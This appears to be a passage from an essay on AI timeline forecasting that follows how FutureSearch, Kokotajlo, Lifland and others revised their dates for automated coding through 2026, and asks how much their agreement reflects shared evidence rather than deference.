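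A third reader doubted that his friends could use a distribution. Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out AI of this kind before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

Ord's case is weakest in its assumption that the forecasters are "peers". If one group keeps predicting better than another, the weights in the mixture should shift toward it, and the distribution should narrow. Short-term scores can't yet show which group predicts better, because in Epoch AI's 2025 survey people with early and late dates for human-level AI did about equally well. His advice therefore still holds for dates that depend on what a benchmark score means for real work.

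### FutureSearch and its co-authors

The forecasters behind AI 2027 left an unusually full record of a disagreement. FutureSearch wrote part of the April 2025 timelines forecast and gave the latest dates in it. Its forecasters had visited the AI Futures Project in Berkeley and had studied and adapted its models, so the two groups disagreed even though they were using versions of the same models. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) published the disagreement in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* on the day the scenario came out.

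They gave three reasons. First, research would be slower to automate because real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years, and researchers need a lot of context about their organisation and colleagues. Second, AI companies might put their effort into consumer products. OpenAI was then talking more about revenue than about transformative AI, while the scenario requires at least one company to devote most of its resources to AI for its own use. Third, if progress was slower than the scenario assumed, governments would have more time to step in. The United States had announced large tariffs the day before.

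During 2025 the other forecasters moved their dates toward FutureSearch's. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was in late 2029 and Lifland's was 2032, the same as FutureSearch's own date. Nikola Jurkovic, another co-author, now expected a wait of four years instead of three. An outside observer could take these changes as a sign that all three were gradually accepting FutureSearch's argument.

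Their reasons were different. Kokotajlo cited improved forecasting models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. In the improved model, AI had a smaller role in speeding up its own development, which is close to FutureSearch's point about experiments and lends it some support. Distracted companies and government intervention played no part in the change.

FutureSearch's date of 2032 was an unadjusted model output for the superhuman coder. Lifland's date, also 2032, was for AC, an easier milestone, and already included his adjustment. The match was a coincidence, so it was not a reason to be more confident in 2032.

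In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI was getting better at coding faster than they had expected. Deference played a small part at most, through the weight they gave to company researchers' opinions. Both were responding to the same few measurements and moved their dates by similar amounts, so the gap between their forecasts hardly changed.

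In April 2026, FutureSearch also moved its forecast earlier, but only from 2032 to 2031, and its reasons are harder to assess. It pointed to many parallels between events and the AI 2027 scenario. For example, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, an ability that emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, much as the scenario had described. This evidence about AI's abilities bears directly on when coding will be automated.

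Other parallels were political. The Pentagon had signed a contract with Anthropic and later tried to blacklist the company, which FutureSearch compared with the scenario's account of officials sidelining people sympathetic to AI safety. This parallel suggests political insight, but it isn't an obvious reason to expect automated coding sooner. In 2025 FutureSearch had listed government intervention as a reason for delay. A year later it still thought intervention caused real friction, but asked whether it would slow development very much. Trusting forecasters' dates more because their political predictions came true is a weakly justified form of deference, since someone can understand politics well and still misjudge how fast AI improves.

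### Why the authors did not converge

A reader of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update found it odd that Lifland and Kokotajlo still published separate sections with different dates. The reader asked whether they were failing to persuade each other or were independent researchers sharing a channel. The reader didn't expect to learn much from studying their work if they didn't make strong updates toward a shared view.

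A theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976 supports this expectation. If two rational people start from the same prior probabilities, and the probability each now gives an event is common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. But Lifland and Kokotajlo don't start from the same priors. They set many of the model's inputs by intuition, and they disagree most about the 90th percentile, where there is the least evidence to bring their estimates closer.

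Other readers defended the separate forecasts. One found it interesting in itself that people with similar information expected quite different speeds. Another, in a parallel discussion, would have wanted a single message from a campaigning group, but preferred forecasters to disagree freely, at least until one of them had clearly done better on predictions whose dates had passed.

The two men were right to publish separate dates. If they had split the difference in August, the reader would have seen one date and presumably trusted it more, although nobody would have learned anything new. The reader was also right that when two people use the same model and disagree by more than two years, the model doesn't determine their dates, and outsiders shouldn't treat its output as if it did.

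A reader pointed out that the ratio between the times left until Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates had grown. Lifland thought the ratio was a poor measure, since medians of one day and ten days would call for much the same action, but he found the lasting gap between their forecasts somewhat concerning. A colleague said the gap was causing him increasing "angst" and that the group should discuss it more.

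METR's study of Anthropic in November 2026 closed much of the gap between the forecasters before discussion did. After the study, Lifland and colleagues all came to expect SAR in 2027. The reader had asked for this kind of convergence, in which the same evidence moves everyone.

The group still deferred to METR to some extent, because its estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration, which outsiders couldn't check. Mother Jones reports that one of METR's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Several forecasters who moved to 2027 in the same week were partly relying on the judgment of the same four researchers, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than their number suggests,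 though none of this shows that METR's guess was wrong.

However, later that month OpenAI published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase in its rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. Mowshowitz, who had read the same METR report as everyone else, wrote on his blog, thezvi, that he thought SAR in 2027 was less likely than the group did.
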